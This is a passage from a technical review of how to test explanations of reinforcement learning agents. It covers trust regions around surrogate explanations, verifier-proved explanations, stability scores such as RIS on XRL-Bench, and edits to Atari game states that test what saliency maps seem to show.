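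Another experiment tested whether boxes can be used to detect a false explanation. Each surrogate gave a certain feature no influence. The box was usually long in that feature's direction if the model ignored the feature, and much shorter if the model used it. One box was short even though the explanation was correct, because the algorithm doesn't always find the largest box. A long side is therefore good evidence that the explanation extends in that direction, but a short side is weak evidence that it doesn't.

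*RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) instead approximates the region where a model's output stays close to its original value. The approximation has flat faces, and features are ranked by how far each must move to leave it. The paper's example uses the same score as the toy policy, xy, at the point (0, 0). Changing x or y alone leaves the score at 0, which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters. RbX returns a diamond that reaches about 1.4 along each axis, which correctly shows that both do. The score stays within 0.5 of zero throughout the diamond, but the toy agent moves right in two quarters of the diamond and left in the other two.

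### Where a ReLU policy is exactly linear

For some networks, the region where an explanation is exact follows from the weights. Many policy networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function of the state. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, write the output in region ω as

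$$f(x)=\alpha_\omega^{\top}x+\beta_\omega$$

Flat boundaries separate the region from its neighbours. Inside it, the slopes α and the constant β are the same everywhere, so the gradient of the network's raw output is the same in every state and the surrogate built from it has no error. The surrogate may still have errors if the policy then converts the raw output into probabilities.

Suppose an agent's score for moving right is max(0, x + y) − max(0, y). At the state A = (1, 2), x + y and y are both positive, so the score is x + y − y = x, and its gradient is (1, 0). The explanation "only x matters" is exact as long as x + y and y both stay positive. The largest square centered on A that meets these conditions has a half-width of 1.5. If y becomes negative while x + y stays positive, the score becomes x + y, and y matters as much as x.

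The explanation remains useful just past the boundary because the network's output is continuous. Just past y = 0, the old surrogate has an error of only |y|. If the user tolerates an error of 0.25, the half-width of the trust region grows from 1.5 to 1.625. The gradient, however, is wrong as soon as the boundary is crossed, so a feature ranking can be wrong where the predicted score is still accurate.

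Finding the region around one state takes little computation, since each unit contributes at most one boundary condition. Finding all the regions is much harder, because a network with 64 units has 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive units, although most usually correspond to no region. To reuse one explanation, a user needs only the region around the state it explains.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often agents cross these boundaries. They trained policies with 32 to 192 units on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. For each run, they connected successive states by straight lines and counted every boundary on the way. This includes regions that the agent jumps over between two steps. Their measure of density is

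$$\rho=\frac{R}{N L}$$

where R is the number of crossings, N the number of units and L the length of the path through the state space. The average distance between crossings is L/R, or 1/(ρN). At a given density, doubling the number of units therefore halves the distance over which an explanation stays exact.

For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the number of crossings along the fully trained agent's path rose by about 50% during training. Density along this path ended in the same range as along paths of random actions. Training therefore did not produce unusually fine regions where the agent spends its time, so explanations of its usual states should stay exact over roughly the same distances as explanations of other states. The running agent also returned to earlier regions because its gait repeats, so an explanation can stop being exact mid-stride and become exact again in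 the next stride.

Networks trained to copy these agents' recorded actions achieved similar rewards but had many fewer crossings. Two policies that perform a task equally well may therefore differ in how far their explanations hold in nearby states. The copies also started from different initial weights, which may explain part of the difference in crossings.

Cohan and colleagues studied the complexity of policies and did not test explanations. Crossing a region boundary may change the slopes a lot or hardly at all, so the number of crossings doesn't show how often an explanation becomes misleading. Someone could measure this directly by recording the gradient on both sides of each crossing and comparing how the two gradients rank the features.

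### Explanations proved by a verifier

Sampling a region always leaves some doubt about the states nobody tested. A verifier is a program that either finds a counterexample to a claim about a neural network or proves that none exists. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier to prove that explanations of reinforcement learning agents are correct. Each explanation is a set of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the same action whatever values the other features take.

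In the ReLU example above, suppose y can only be between 0 and 5. Keeping x = 1, its value at A, then guarantees a move to the right, because the score is 1 for every possible y. The verifier searches for a state with x = 1 where the agent moves left and proves that none exists.

Bassan and colleagues extend this claim to a run of k steps. The explanation names some features at each step, and the proof shows that the policy takes the same k actions as long as those features stay fixed. The verifier accounts for how one state leads to the next. For example, if a feature can't change between two steps, it only has to appear in the explanation once.

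A simple way to find an explanation is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would allow a different action. Checking a whole run of k steps at once requires k linked copies of the network, and the time to verify them can grow exponentially. Bassan and colleagues prove that they can instead check the run one step at a time, using a single copy of the network for each check. The resulting explanation is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but a smaller explanation may exist.

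The smallest explanation can be found by collecting sets of features that can alter an action when changed together. Every valid explanation must include at least one feature from each set, so the smallest explanation is the smallest selection of features that meets this condition.

The researchers tested the methods on agents in GridWorld, where the state has eight features and the agent moves around obstacles to a target. They used 931 runs of up to 14 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step.

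| Method | Average time | Average features in explanation | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, whole run at once | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal, step by step | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest, whole run at once | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Smallest, from sets that alter an action | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The times cover only the solved runs. Both methods should give the same size for the same run, but in the last two rows the largest explanations had 32 features with the first method and 16 with the second, which failed on only three runs. Either all of the first method's explanations with more than 16 features came from those three runs, or some of them were not the smallest possible.

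In one run of eight steps, the smallest explanation used five of the 64 feature values, which covered part of the agent's location at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth. Any run that matches these five values must contain the same eight actions. This proves that the explanation can be reused, even in states that are far from the original in every other feature.

However, the fixed features must match exactly. This is reasonable for grid coordinates, which often repeat, but less so for readings from a robot's distance sensors. Bassan and colleagues also tested TurtleBot, a wheeled robot that navigates partly by such readings. If a fixed reading changes from 1.00 to 1.01 metres, the proof no longer applies, even if the robot would do the same thing. In a continuous space, the matching states form a slice with no volume. A more useful proof would allow an interval for each fixed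 feature, which would turn the slice into a box like those of Havasi and colleagues.

### How often the agent visits the region

The sampling guarantees concern volume, but the agent doesn't visit all parts of a box equally often. Suppose a box has ten features, and the agent's states cover 40% of the box's width in each. These states fill 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, of the box's volume. A surrogate could be wrong in nearly all of these states while the box has a purity of 99.99%. A test with 459 uniform samples would miss that part of the box about 95% of the time.

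Havasi and colleagues also tested their boxes on artificial data in ten dimensions. The boxes for linear surrogates contained an average of 53% of the points in the original input's cluster, compared with 14% for the greedy method. For a policy, the corresponding figure would be the share of the agent's nearby states that lie inside the box.

The shape of a box also matters more for an agent than for a classifier. In the toy policy, where each move to the right raises x by 1, the agent leaves the square of half-width 0.5 around A in a single step. It stays for five steps in a strip that extends 5 units from A in x and 0.05 in y. The two boxes have the same area, so a search that maximises volume does not favour the strip.

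Small risks also add up over a run. If an explanation had a 99% chance of staying valid at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it would be valid for 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Raising this to 99% would require a 99.99% chance at each step. Supporting that figure with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 sampled states without a failure, instead of 459.

Successive states in a real run resemble each other, so the steps are not independent, and the purity of a box does not determine the share of runs without a failure. If 1% of all steps are failures, the share of 100-step runs without a failure could be anywhere from 0%, if every run has exactly one failure, to 99%, if 1% of runs fail at every step.

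Testing whole runs avoids any assumption about how failures cluster. A researcher could start the agent at random states in the region, let it act for 100 steps or until it leaves, and count the run as a success only if the explanation holds at every step. If 459 independent runs all succeed, which takes at most 45,900 steps, the researcher can claim with 99% confidence that the explanation holds throughout at least 99% of such runs. The starting states should be drawn from recorded play, because uniform sampling would include parts of the region the agent never visits. The researcher should also report how long the agent stayed in the region, because an explanation that holds until the agent leaves is of little use if it leaves after one step.

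## Stability scores under small changes to the state

Certifying a region around one state can take thousands of queries. The most common automatic test needs fewer. It changes the state slightly, generates an explanation for the new state, and compares it with the original explanation. A small difference gives a good score. This measures how stable the explanations are, which is only indirect evidence that the first explanation would still be true in the second state.

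### The Lipschitz ratio and relative input stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is any input within distance ε of it, and e_x and e_x′ are their attributions, written as lists of numbers. The double bars with a 2 mean straight-line length. A ratio of 3 means that somewhere in the neighbourhood the explanation moves three times as far as the input. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal, so they use the ratio only to compare methods.

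The tests used classifiers and regression models. In one test, a search found an altered photograph of a dog that looks almost identical to the original. The model's probability for the breed changed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency maps were very different. Methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

Relative input stability, or RIS, replaces the distances with proportional changes:

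$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'\in N_x}\frac{\left\lVert\frac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

N_x is the set of neighbours tried, and the divisions inside the bars apply to each feature separately. p sets the norm, with p = 2 giving ordinary Euclidean length. The small positive number ε_min prevents division by zero when the input hardly changes. Because RIS measures proportional changes, it can be used to compare methods whose attributions have different sizes. Multiplying every attribution by 100 would multiply the Lipschitz ratio by 100 but leave RIS the same.

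XRL-Bench, the best-known benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, credits RIS to the 2018 paper, but that paper contains only the Lipschitz ratio. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIS as an extension of that ratio. The 2022 paper also requires x′ to have the same predicted class as x, which for a policy means the same action. XRL-Bench's formula omits this condition.

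### What RIS measures in the toy policy

The toy policy moves right when xy is positive. The table compares three explanations of its score at A = (1, 2). Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. The third method returns (1, 1) for every state without using the policy. One RIS column uses B = (2, 1) as A's only neighbour, and the other uses (2, 2), which the agent reaches from A if moving right adds 1 to x.

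| Explanation | At A | At B | At (2, 2) | RIS with B | RIS with (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Fixed answer | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

From A to B, one component of the gradient changes by 50% and the other by 100%. The two features change by the same percentages, so the gradient's RIS is √1.25 / √1.25 = 1. Gradient times input does not change, so its RIS is 0. Both explanations are correct, and both scores use the same policy and states. The scores differ because the gradient's ranking of x and y reverses between the two states, while gradient times input assigns x and y the same equal contributions in both.

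The order of these two methods reverses when the neighbour is (2, 2). A ranking of explanation methods by stability can therefore depend on which neighbours the tester chooses.

The fixed answer gets a perfect score in both columns because it never changes, so a low RIS cannot show that an explanation is true.

RIS can also be high because a negligible attribution changes by a large percentage. Suppose the state has a third feature that the policy ignores, with the same value at A and B. An explanation method that relies on random samples gives attributions of (2, 2, 0.001) at A and (2, 2, 0.011) at B. The third attribution has grown by 1,000%, which raises RIS from 0 to about 8.9, while the Lipschitz ratio for the same pair is only 0.007. If the method correctly gave the ignored feature exactly 0 at A, computing RIS would involve dividing by zero, because the numerator divides by the attributions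 at A and ε_min applies only to the denominator.

### XRL-Bench

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated RIS for seven explanation methods on agents trained in six environments. In four of these, the state is a list of features: Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions. In the other two, Break Out and Pong, the state is an image. The basketball agent learned with an actor-critic algorithm and the other five with deep Q-networks. They let each trained agent play and saved between 3,776 and 219,392 state-action pairs per environment.

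DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients work backwards through the network. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA change features and record the effect on the agent's outputs. TabularLIME fits a linear surrogate. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the policy and then calculates SHAP values for the trees. TabularSHAP and TabularLIME do not apply to images. Lower scores are better, and the best in each row is in bold.

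| Environment | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | SARFA | Perturbation Saliency | TabularLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City | **1.023** | 1.261 | 1.419 | 1.465 | 1.071 | 1.357 | 1.901 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.646 | **2.623** | 3.134 | 2.800 | 6.408 | 4.878 | 2.871 |
| Cart Pole | 30.734 | 21.104 | 18.520 | **13.713** | 54.193 | 54.694 | 34.063 |
| Flappy Bird | 11.403 | **7.355** | 10.732 | 10.339 | 10.419 | 11.940 | 14.691 |
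| Break Out | – | 0.375 | 0.659 | **0.109** | 0.653 | 0.649 | – |
| Pong | – | **0.044** | 5.490 | 0.758 | 2.291 | 3.570 | – |

Xiong and colleagues call DeepSHAP the most stable method, followed by Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. DeepSHAP has the best score in three of the six environments, though its lead in one of them, Lunar Lander, is less than 1%. In the four environments with feature lists, it also has the best average rank, 2.0 out of 7, ahead of TabularSHAP and Integrated Gradients at 3.0. The evidence for GradientSHAP's stability is weaker, since it has the worst score in both image environments.

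The scores range from 0.044 to 54.694 and are not comparable across environments. Averaging the raw scores over the four environments with feature lists would rank Integrated Gradients first, with 7.1 against DeepSHAP's 8.1, but only because of its lead in Cart Pole.

Part of the variation probably comes from the policies themselves. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove for several explanation methods that smoother models lead to more stable explanations. The score x + y has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient's RIS would be 0 instead of 1.

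The benchmark's scores would be easier to interpret if it also reported RIS for random attributions and for a fixed explanation that contains no information about the policy. Agarwal and colleagues included random attributions in their own tests on three datasets.

### Comparing stability with fidelity

Xiong and colleagues also measured fidelity in four ways. Two measures replace features with a reference value such as zero and record how often the policy's action stays the same. If an explanation is right, replacing the important features should change the action often, and replacing the unimportant ones should change it rarely. The other two add a little noise to the important or unimportant features and record how much the policy's output changes. The table lists the results for the basketball game from most to least stable.

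| Method | RIS (lower is better) | Action kept, important features replaced (lower) | Action kept, unimportant features replaced (higher) | Output change, noise on important features (higher) | Output change, noise on unimportant features (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1.023 | 0.214 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.662 |
| SARFA | 1.071 | 0.361 | 0.709 | 0.952 | 0.665 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.261 | 0.337 | 0.493 | 0.790 | 0.712 |
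| Perturbation Saliency | 1.357 | 0.364 | 0.687 | 0.951 | 0.680 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.419 | 0.326 | 0.523 | 0.766 | 0.690 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.465 | 0.323 | 0.522 | 0.808 | 0.688 |
| TabularLIME | 1.901 | 0.215 | 0.779 | 0.954 | 0.274 |

TabularLIME is the least stable method here but ranks first or second on all four fidelity measures, so someone choosing a method by RIS alone would reject one that scores well on fidelity.

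In Flappy Bird, DeepSHAP is the most stable method by a wide margin, but it ranks the features poorly by this test. The agent kept its action more often when the features DeepSHAP ranked as important were missing (0.542) than when the unimportant ones were (0.472), the reverse of what an accurate ranking would produce.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The rank correlation between RIS and the first fidelity measure is 0.90 in Lunar Lander and 0.64 in Cart Pole, but −0.14 in the basketball game and −0.18 in Flappy Bird. These figures are rough because they compare only seven methods, but they show that a good stability score does not reliably predict good fidelity.

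The fidelity scores also have problems. Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by attribution and by its absolute value, then reported whichever ranking gave the better result. The reference value also affects the scores. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five methods on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 states per game. They started from a fully obscured screen, uncovered pixels in the saliency map's order of importance, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned.

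In Pac-Man, a method that covers patches of the screen had a fidelity score of 3.08 for the agent's value estimate when the test blacked out pixels, far above the 0.53 for random saliency maps. When the test replaced pixels with random noise, the method scored 0.54 and the random maps 0.85. No method did well in every version of the test, so a stability score should be reported with fidelity scores from more than one version.

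Huber and colleagues did not score stability, but one of their tests would detect a method that always gives the same answer. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. The maps from such a method would stay the same. Among the methods they tested, Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles of the screen, produced maps that changed little when they randomised the output layer. They traced this to its formula, which adds up the effects on all actions, and fixed it by measuring only the effect on the chosen action.

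### When an explanation ought to change

An unstable explanation can be correct if the policy's reasons change between the two states. This is most obvious where the action changes. Suppose the toy agent's score for moving left is −xy, and the explanation is the gradient of the chosen action's score. At (h, 2), with h slightly above zero, the agent moves right and the gradient is (2, h). At (−h, 2) it moves left and the gradient is (−2, h). The Lipschitz ratio for this pair is

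$$\frac{4}{2h}=\frac{2}{h}$$

which is 20 for h = 0.1 and 200 for h = 0.01. The ratio grows without limit as the two states approach the boundary, although both gradients are right. A higher x supports the move to the right, and a lower x supports the move to the left.

RIS gives the same pair a score of 1, because x is so close to zero that a tiny step counts as a change of 200%. The score also depends on where the scale of x starts. If the user recorded every value of x as 10 higher, h = 0.1 would become 10.1 and the RIS would rise to 101, even though the agent's behaviour would be the same.

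The reasons for an action can also change while the action stays the same. Suppose a driving agent's score is the larger of two danger readings, one for the car in front and one for a pedestrian, and the agent brakes when the score is above 0.5. With readings of 0.61 and 0.60, the gradient of the score is (1, 0), so only the car matters. With 0.60 and 0.61, it is (0, 1), so only the pedestrian matters. The agent brakes in both states, but the Lipschitz ratio is 100. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about the slope of the score in at least one of the states.

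Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this difficulty when they ask whether explanations should be robust if the model isn't. Their answer depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging a model needs to see every influence on its output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that are consistent across the neighbourhood, and may reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the model. For the driving agent, the developer would want to see the switch from car to pedestrian, while a passenger might find "something is too close" more useful.

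Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, so they propose two more scores. These divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or in its internal representation, instead of the change in the input. The output version doesn't solve the problem. The toy score is 2 at both A and B, so the output doesn't change between them and the denominator is only ε_min. If ε_min is 0.001, the gradient's score is about 1,118, even though the gradient is right at both states. The representation version could allow for different reasons behind the same output, but it requires access to the network, and the distance between representations only roughly indicates whether the reasons differ.

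### Stability from smoothing and instability from sampling

Smoothing can improve a stability score without making the explanation any truer. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, it was the most stable method on the scores based on outputs and representations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most

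$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where ∇f_max is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit. If an agent's score were sin x, for instance, the true slope at x = 0 would be 1, but with σ = 2 SmoothGrad would report e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The smoothed figure describes the average slope over a wide area, which may be what the user wants, but it is a poor account of the slope at that state.

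Explanation methods that draw random samples can score poorly on stability because of the sampling alone. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME is unstable by design because each call generates a new set of altered inputs. If two runs on the same state typically differ by 0.1, two runs on states 0.01 apart will have a Lipschitz ratio of about 10 even if the policy behaves identically in both, and the ratio rises as the states get closer.

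For classifiers, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures the variation between runs separately, by running the explanation method repeatedly on one input and averaging the similarity between the results. A test of a policy should do this first, because a difference between the explanations for two states means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs on one state.

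### Comparing consecutive time steps

The states an agent visits during play are a natural source of nearby states. Researchers often explain every state in an episode, but they usually inspect the results by eye. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) presented videos of saliency maps over whole games, and Saulières describes later work that calculates SHAP values for each state of an episode to summarise the policy.

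Reading such plots by eye is risky. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) plots SHAP values over 50 episodes of a pole-balancing task and finds that feature 0, which it labels the pole's angle, becomes dominant. The paper says this matches physical intuition. In the standard CartPole environment, however, feature 0 is the cart's position, and the pole's angle is feature 2. If the library used the standard order, the plot actually shows the cart's position becoming dominant.

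Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a numerical score for consecutive time steps, ERI-T. It belongs to a family of scores with the form

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where Δ is the average difference between the original explanation and the explanation after a small change. For ERI-T, the change is a move to an adjacent time step. A score of 1 means that the explanation never changes. Because Δ is an average, one extreme pair has less influence than in RIS, which takes the maximum.

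The scores also depend on the difference measure Δ. As the toy agent moves right from A, the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), a distance of 1, which gives a score of 0.5. Gradient times input changes from (2, 2) to (4, 4), which gives 0.26. If Δ instead measures only the change in the attributions' direction, as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, gradient times input scores a perfect 1 and the gradient scores 0.95.

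Sengupta and colleagues tested their scores on brain recordings, human activity data, electricity demand and images, not on reinforcement learning agents. Mutual information and a similar statistic called HSIC were among the most reliable methods in their results. Both measure how strongly a feature and the output are associated across a whole dataset, and Sengupta and colleagues say that they do not produce local attributions. Like the fixed answer, a figure for the whole dataset need not vary from one input to the next. Sengupta and colleagues present their scores as a complement to tests of faithfulness, and this result supports using them that way.

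Comparing saliency maps pixel by pixel can be misleading for agents that take images as input. If all the saliency is on a ball, and the ball moves by its own width between two frames, the two maps have no bright pixels in common, even though all the saliency is still on the ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder et al., 2025) adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and tracks these totals on a fixed set of 50 inputs as training changes the network. A researcher could use the same totals to test stability by keeping the network fixed and letting the state change from frame to frame.

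When an agent receives several recent frames at once, the same frame appears in several successive inputs, and its saliency may differ between them. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found that saliency was inconsistent between overlapping windows of data. For an agent, some inconsistency may be justified, since a frame can matter less as it gets older.

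When an explanation changes between two steps, a user may want to know why. *TripleTree* (2020) looks for the smallest change that accounts for the agent's new action and lies on a plausible path between the two observations. An ordinary nearest counterfactual can involve a change opposite to the one that occurred. If a car speeds up and the agent brakes, for example, the nearest state with braking might be one where the car is slower, which doesn't explain why the agent braked when the car sped up.

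### A better stability test

Few reinforcement learning studies from 2025 and 2026 compute a stability score across neighbouring states. *ORCAID* (2026), which explains policies with rules, rates robustness on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means the explanation "remains unchanged under slight perturbations". A method that gave the same explanation for every state would therefore score 5. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* notes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit attributions in static supervised learning and do not apply directly to policies.

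Three changes would make the existing scores more useful for policies. The first is to restore Agarwal and colleagues' condition and compare a state only with neighbours where the policy chooses the same action. The second is to report how many neighbours this excludes, because a change of action in half of them, for example, is itself a warning sign. The third, possible in small discrete environments, is to take the neighbours from the robustness region in *STACHE*.

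A stability test can also use states from real play instead of random noise, which can produce states that never occur. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a version of their ratio that takes neighbours only from a set of real examples. They used it on a dataset of criminal records, where most features are categories and adding small amounts of noise makes no sense.

Comparing consecutive states from recorded play also saves time. In the basketball game, GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took about 10 seconds per explanation. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 random neighbours per state. Testing 1,000 states that way would take 51,000 explanations and almost six days. Testing 1,000 pairs of consecutive states from one recording would take 1,001 explanations and less than three hours, because every explanation except the first and last is used in two pairs.

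The third change is to measure fidelity in the neighbouring state as well as stability. The tester applies the original state's explanation to the neighbour unchanged, for example by replacing the features it lists as unimportant and checking whether the policy still chooses the same action. Together with the usual comparison of the two states' explanations, this test separates four cases.

| | First explanation still true in the neighbour | First explanation false in the neighbour |
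|---|---|---|
| **New explanation similar** | The explanation carries over | The method missed a change in the policy's reasons |
| **New explanation different** | Several explanations are true, or the method is noisy | The policy's reasons changed, if the new explanation is true |

An ordinary stability score is good for both cases in the top row and bad for both in the bottom row. The columns matter more to someone who wants to reuse explanations. Repeating the test for states one, five and 20 steps apart would also show how long an explanation usually stays true as the agent keeps playing.

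## Editing the game to test what a saliency map seems to show

Stability tests generate neighbouring states with random noise or take them from recorded play, but a researcher who wants to test a specific interpretation of an explanation can create a neighbouring state by editing the game. For example, if a saliency map seems to show that an agent aims at a gap in a wall of bricks, the researcher can move the gap, compute a new map, and check whether the bright area has moved with it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran tests like this on three claims about agents that play Atari games. They conclude that saliency maps can suggest ideas about an agent's behaviour, but that nobody should treat those ideas as explanations without further experiments.

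### Editing pixels and editing the state

A video game stores its state in memory, including the position of every object and the score. At each step it draws a picture from that state, and the agent's network converts the picture into a number for each action, often called a logit. Saliency methods work on the picture, for example by blurring a patch of it. The game could never draw most of these altered pictures, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

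A state intervention changes the game's memory rather than the image, and the game then draws the screen as usual. If a researcher deletes a brick from the state, the wall on the screen has a hole, and the ball can fly through it a moment later. Blurring the same brick changes only what the agent sees.

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions into three classes, according to what changes.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
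|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | moving the player's character somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes more than the researcher intended. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the bricks sideways preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall", but it also changes the gap's distance from the ball and paddle. This makes the edit fat-handed for a claim about aiming, because even a perfect player might aim differently afterwards.

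### Turning a heat map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims based on saliency:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient}\implies\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

A researcher can measure which features a saliency map highlights and observe what the agent does, but has to infer the reasoning that links them. Stating these three parts of a claim separately makes it clear what evidence would count against it. For example, one published claim about the submarine game Seaquest was that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it, but it is unclear what observation could refute this. A testable version would be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position, which a researcher could check by swapping one for the other.

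Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers were using saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims, or 7%, came with further experimental evidence. Those three came from two papers, and another paper made 17 of the 46 claims, so the percentage depends heavily on how many claims each paper made. The survey covers only work up to 2019.

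In all three exceptions, researchers watched what the agent did. In Ms. Pac-Man, visualisations suggested that an agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its usual moves. The same researchers noticed that their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the left. When they inverted the formation of enemy ships, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further runs it usually suffocated.

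### The tunnel in Breakout

For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play two games, Breakout and Amidar. They used A2C, an algorithm in which one network outputs both the action scores and an estimate of the state's value. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages, earning points for each new segment and avoiding five enemies.

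*ToyBox* (2018) explains that the standard Atari emulator provides a game's state only as pixels or raw memory, which makes it hard to edit one object. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games. According to *Toybox* (2019), a user can pause one of these games at any point, export its state, change it and resume play.

The researchers compared three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients (Jacobian saliency), blurring small regions (perturbation saliency) and masking whole objects (object saliency). They defined an object's saliency as the average saliency within a box around it.

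In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the wall to reach the bricks at the top. The saliency map of one frame was bright around such a tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim the ball at them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the bricks sideways. If it were true, they expected the map to stay about equally bright around the tunnel, but it became dimmer there when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. In case this was because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. They also mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness around the tunnel still depended on where the tunnel was.

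Atrey and colleagues conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency. Their result shows that not every tunnel attracts the same saliency, but it doesn't explain why the map changed, because the paper reports only saliency for these edits, not actions or action scores.

### Three ways to read a changed map

The saliency method may have failed to detect that the tunnel matters just as much in the mirrored state. Such failures do occur. When Huber and colleagues randomised an output layer, one method's maps hardly changed.

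A person's interpretation of the saliency map may be too general, because the bright pixels may have mattered for a reason unrelated to tunnels. For example, the agent might respond to the ball reaching the top right corner, whether or not the wall has a gap there.

The policy may treat the mirrored state differently. An agent that always digs on the right during training has little experience of a tunnel on the left, so it may aim for a tunnel on the right but not for one on the left. Both saliency maps would then be accurate, and they would differ because the policy relies on different features in the two states.

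Atrey and colleagues set this last possibility aside by assuming that a learned policy should respond in the same way to edits that preserve meaning. A good policy would do so, but training doesn't guarantee it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), from the same laboratory, had already found evidence against the assumption in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they edited the starting state of Amidar for a deep Q-network. In one example, marking a single segment of the grid as already visited brought the agent closer to finishing the level but reduced its reward by a factor of about ten. When they marked up to four segments, or started the player in a new place, the agent mostly stood still and often died before crossing a single segment.

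The edits had not made the game much harder. New agents that Witty and colleagues trained on the edited versions earned 77% of the normal reward when segments were already marked and 90% when the starting places were new. They also compared the original agent's internal network activity in the edited states with its activity in training. The agent did worst in the states where the two differed most. This comparison would also be useful alongside a saliency test, because a large distance would suggest that the policy processes the edited state differently from those in training.

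### A control that separates the readings

Recording the agent's actions and action scores under the same edit would show which reading is right. For the tunnel, the test could work as follows:

1. Take recorded states that contain a tunnel and mirror each one completely. This includes the ball's direction of travel and any earlier frames in the agent's input, since otherwise the ball would appear to jump.
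2. Record the action and the action scores in both versions, swapping left and right for the mirrored one. If the results differ, the policy treats the two states differently, and there is no reason to expect mirrored maps.
3. Fill in the tunnel with bricks in both versions and record the action scores again. The size of the change measures how much the tunnel matters in each.
4. Compare these changes with the saliency on the tunnel.

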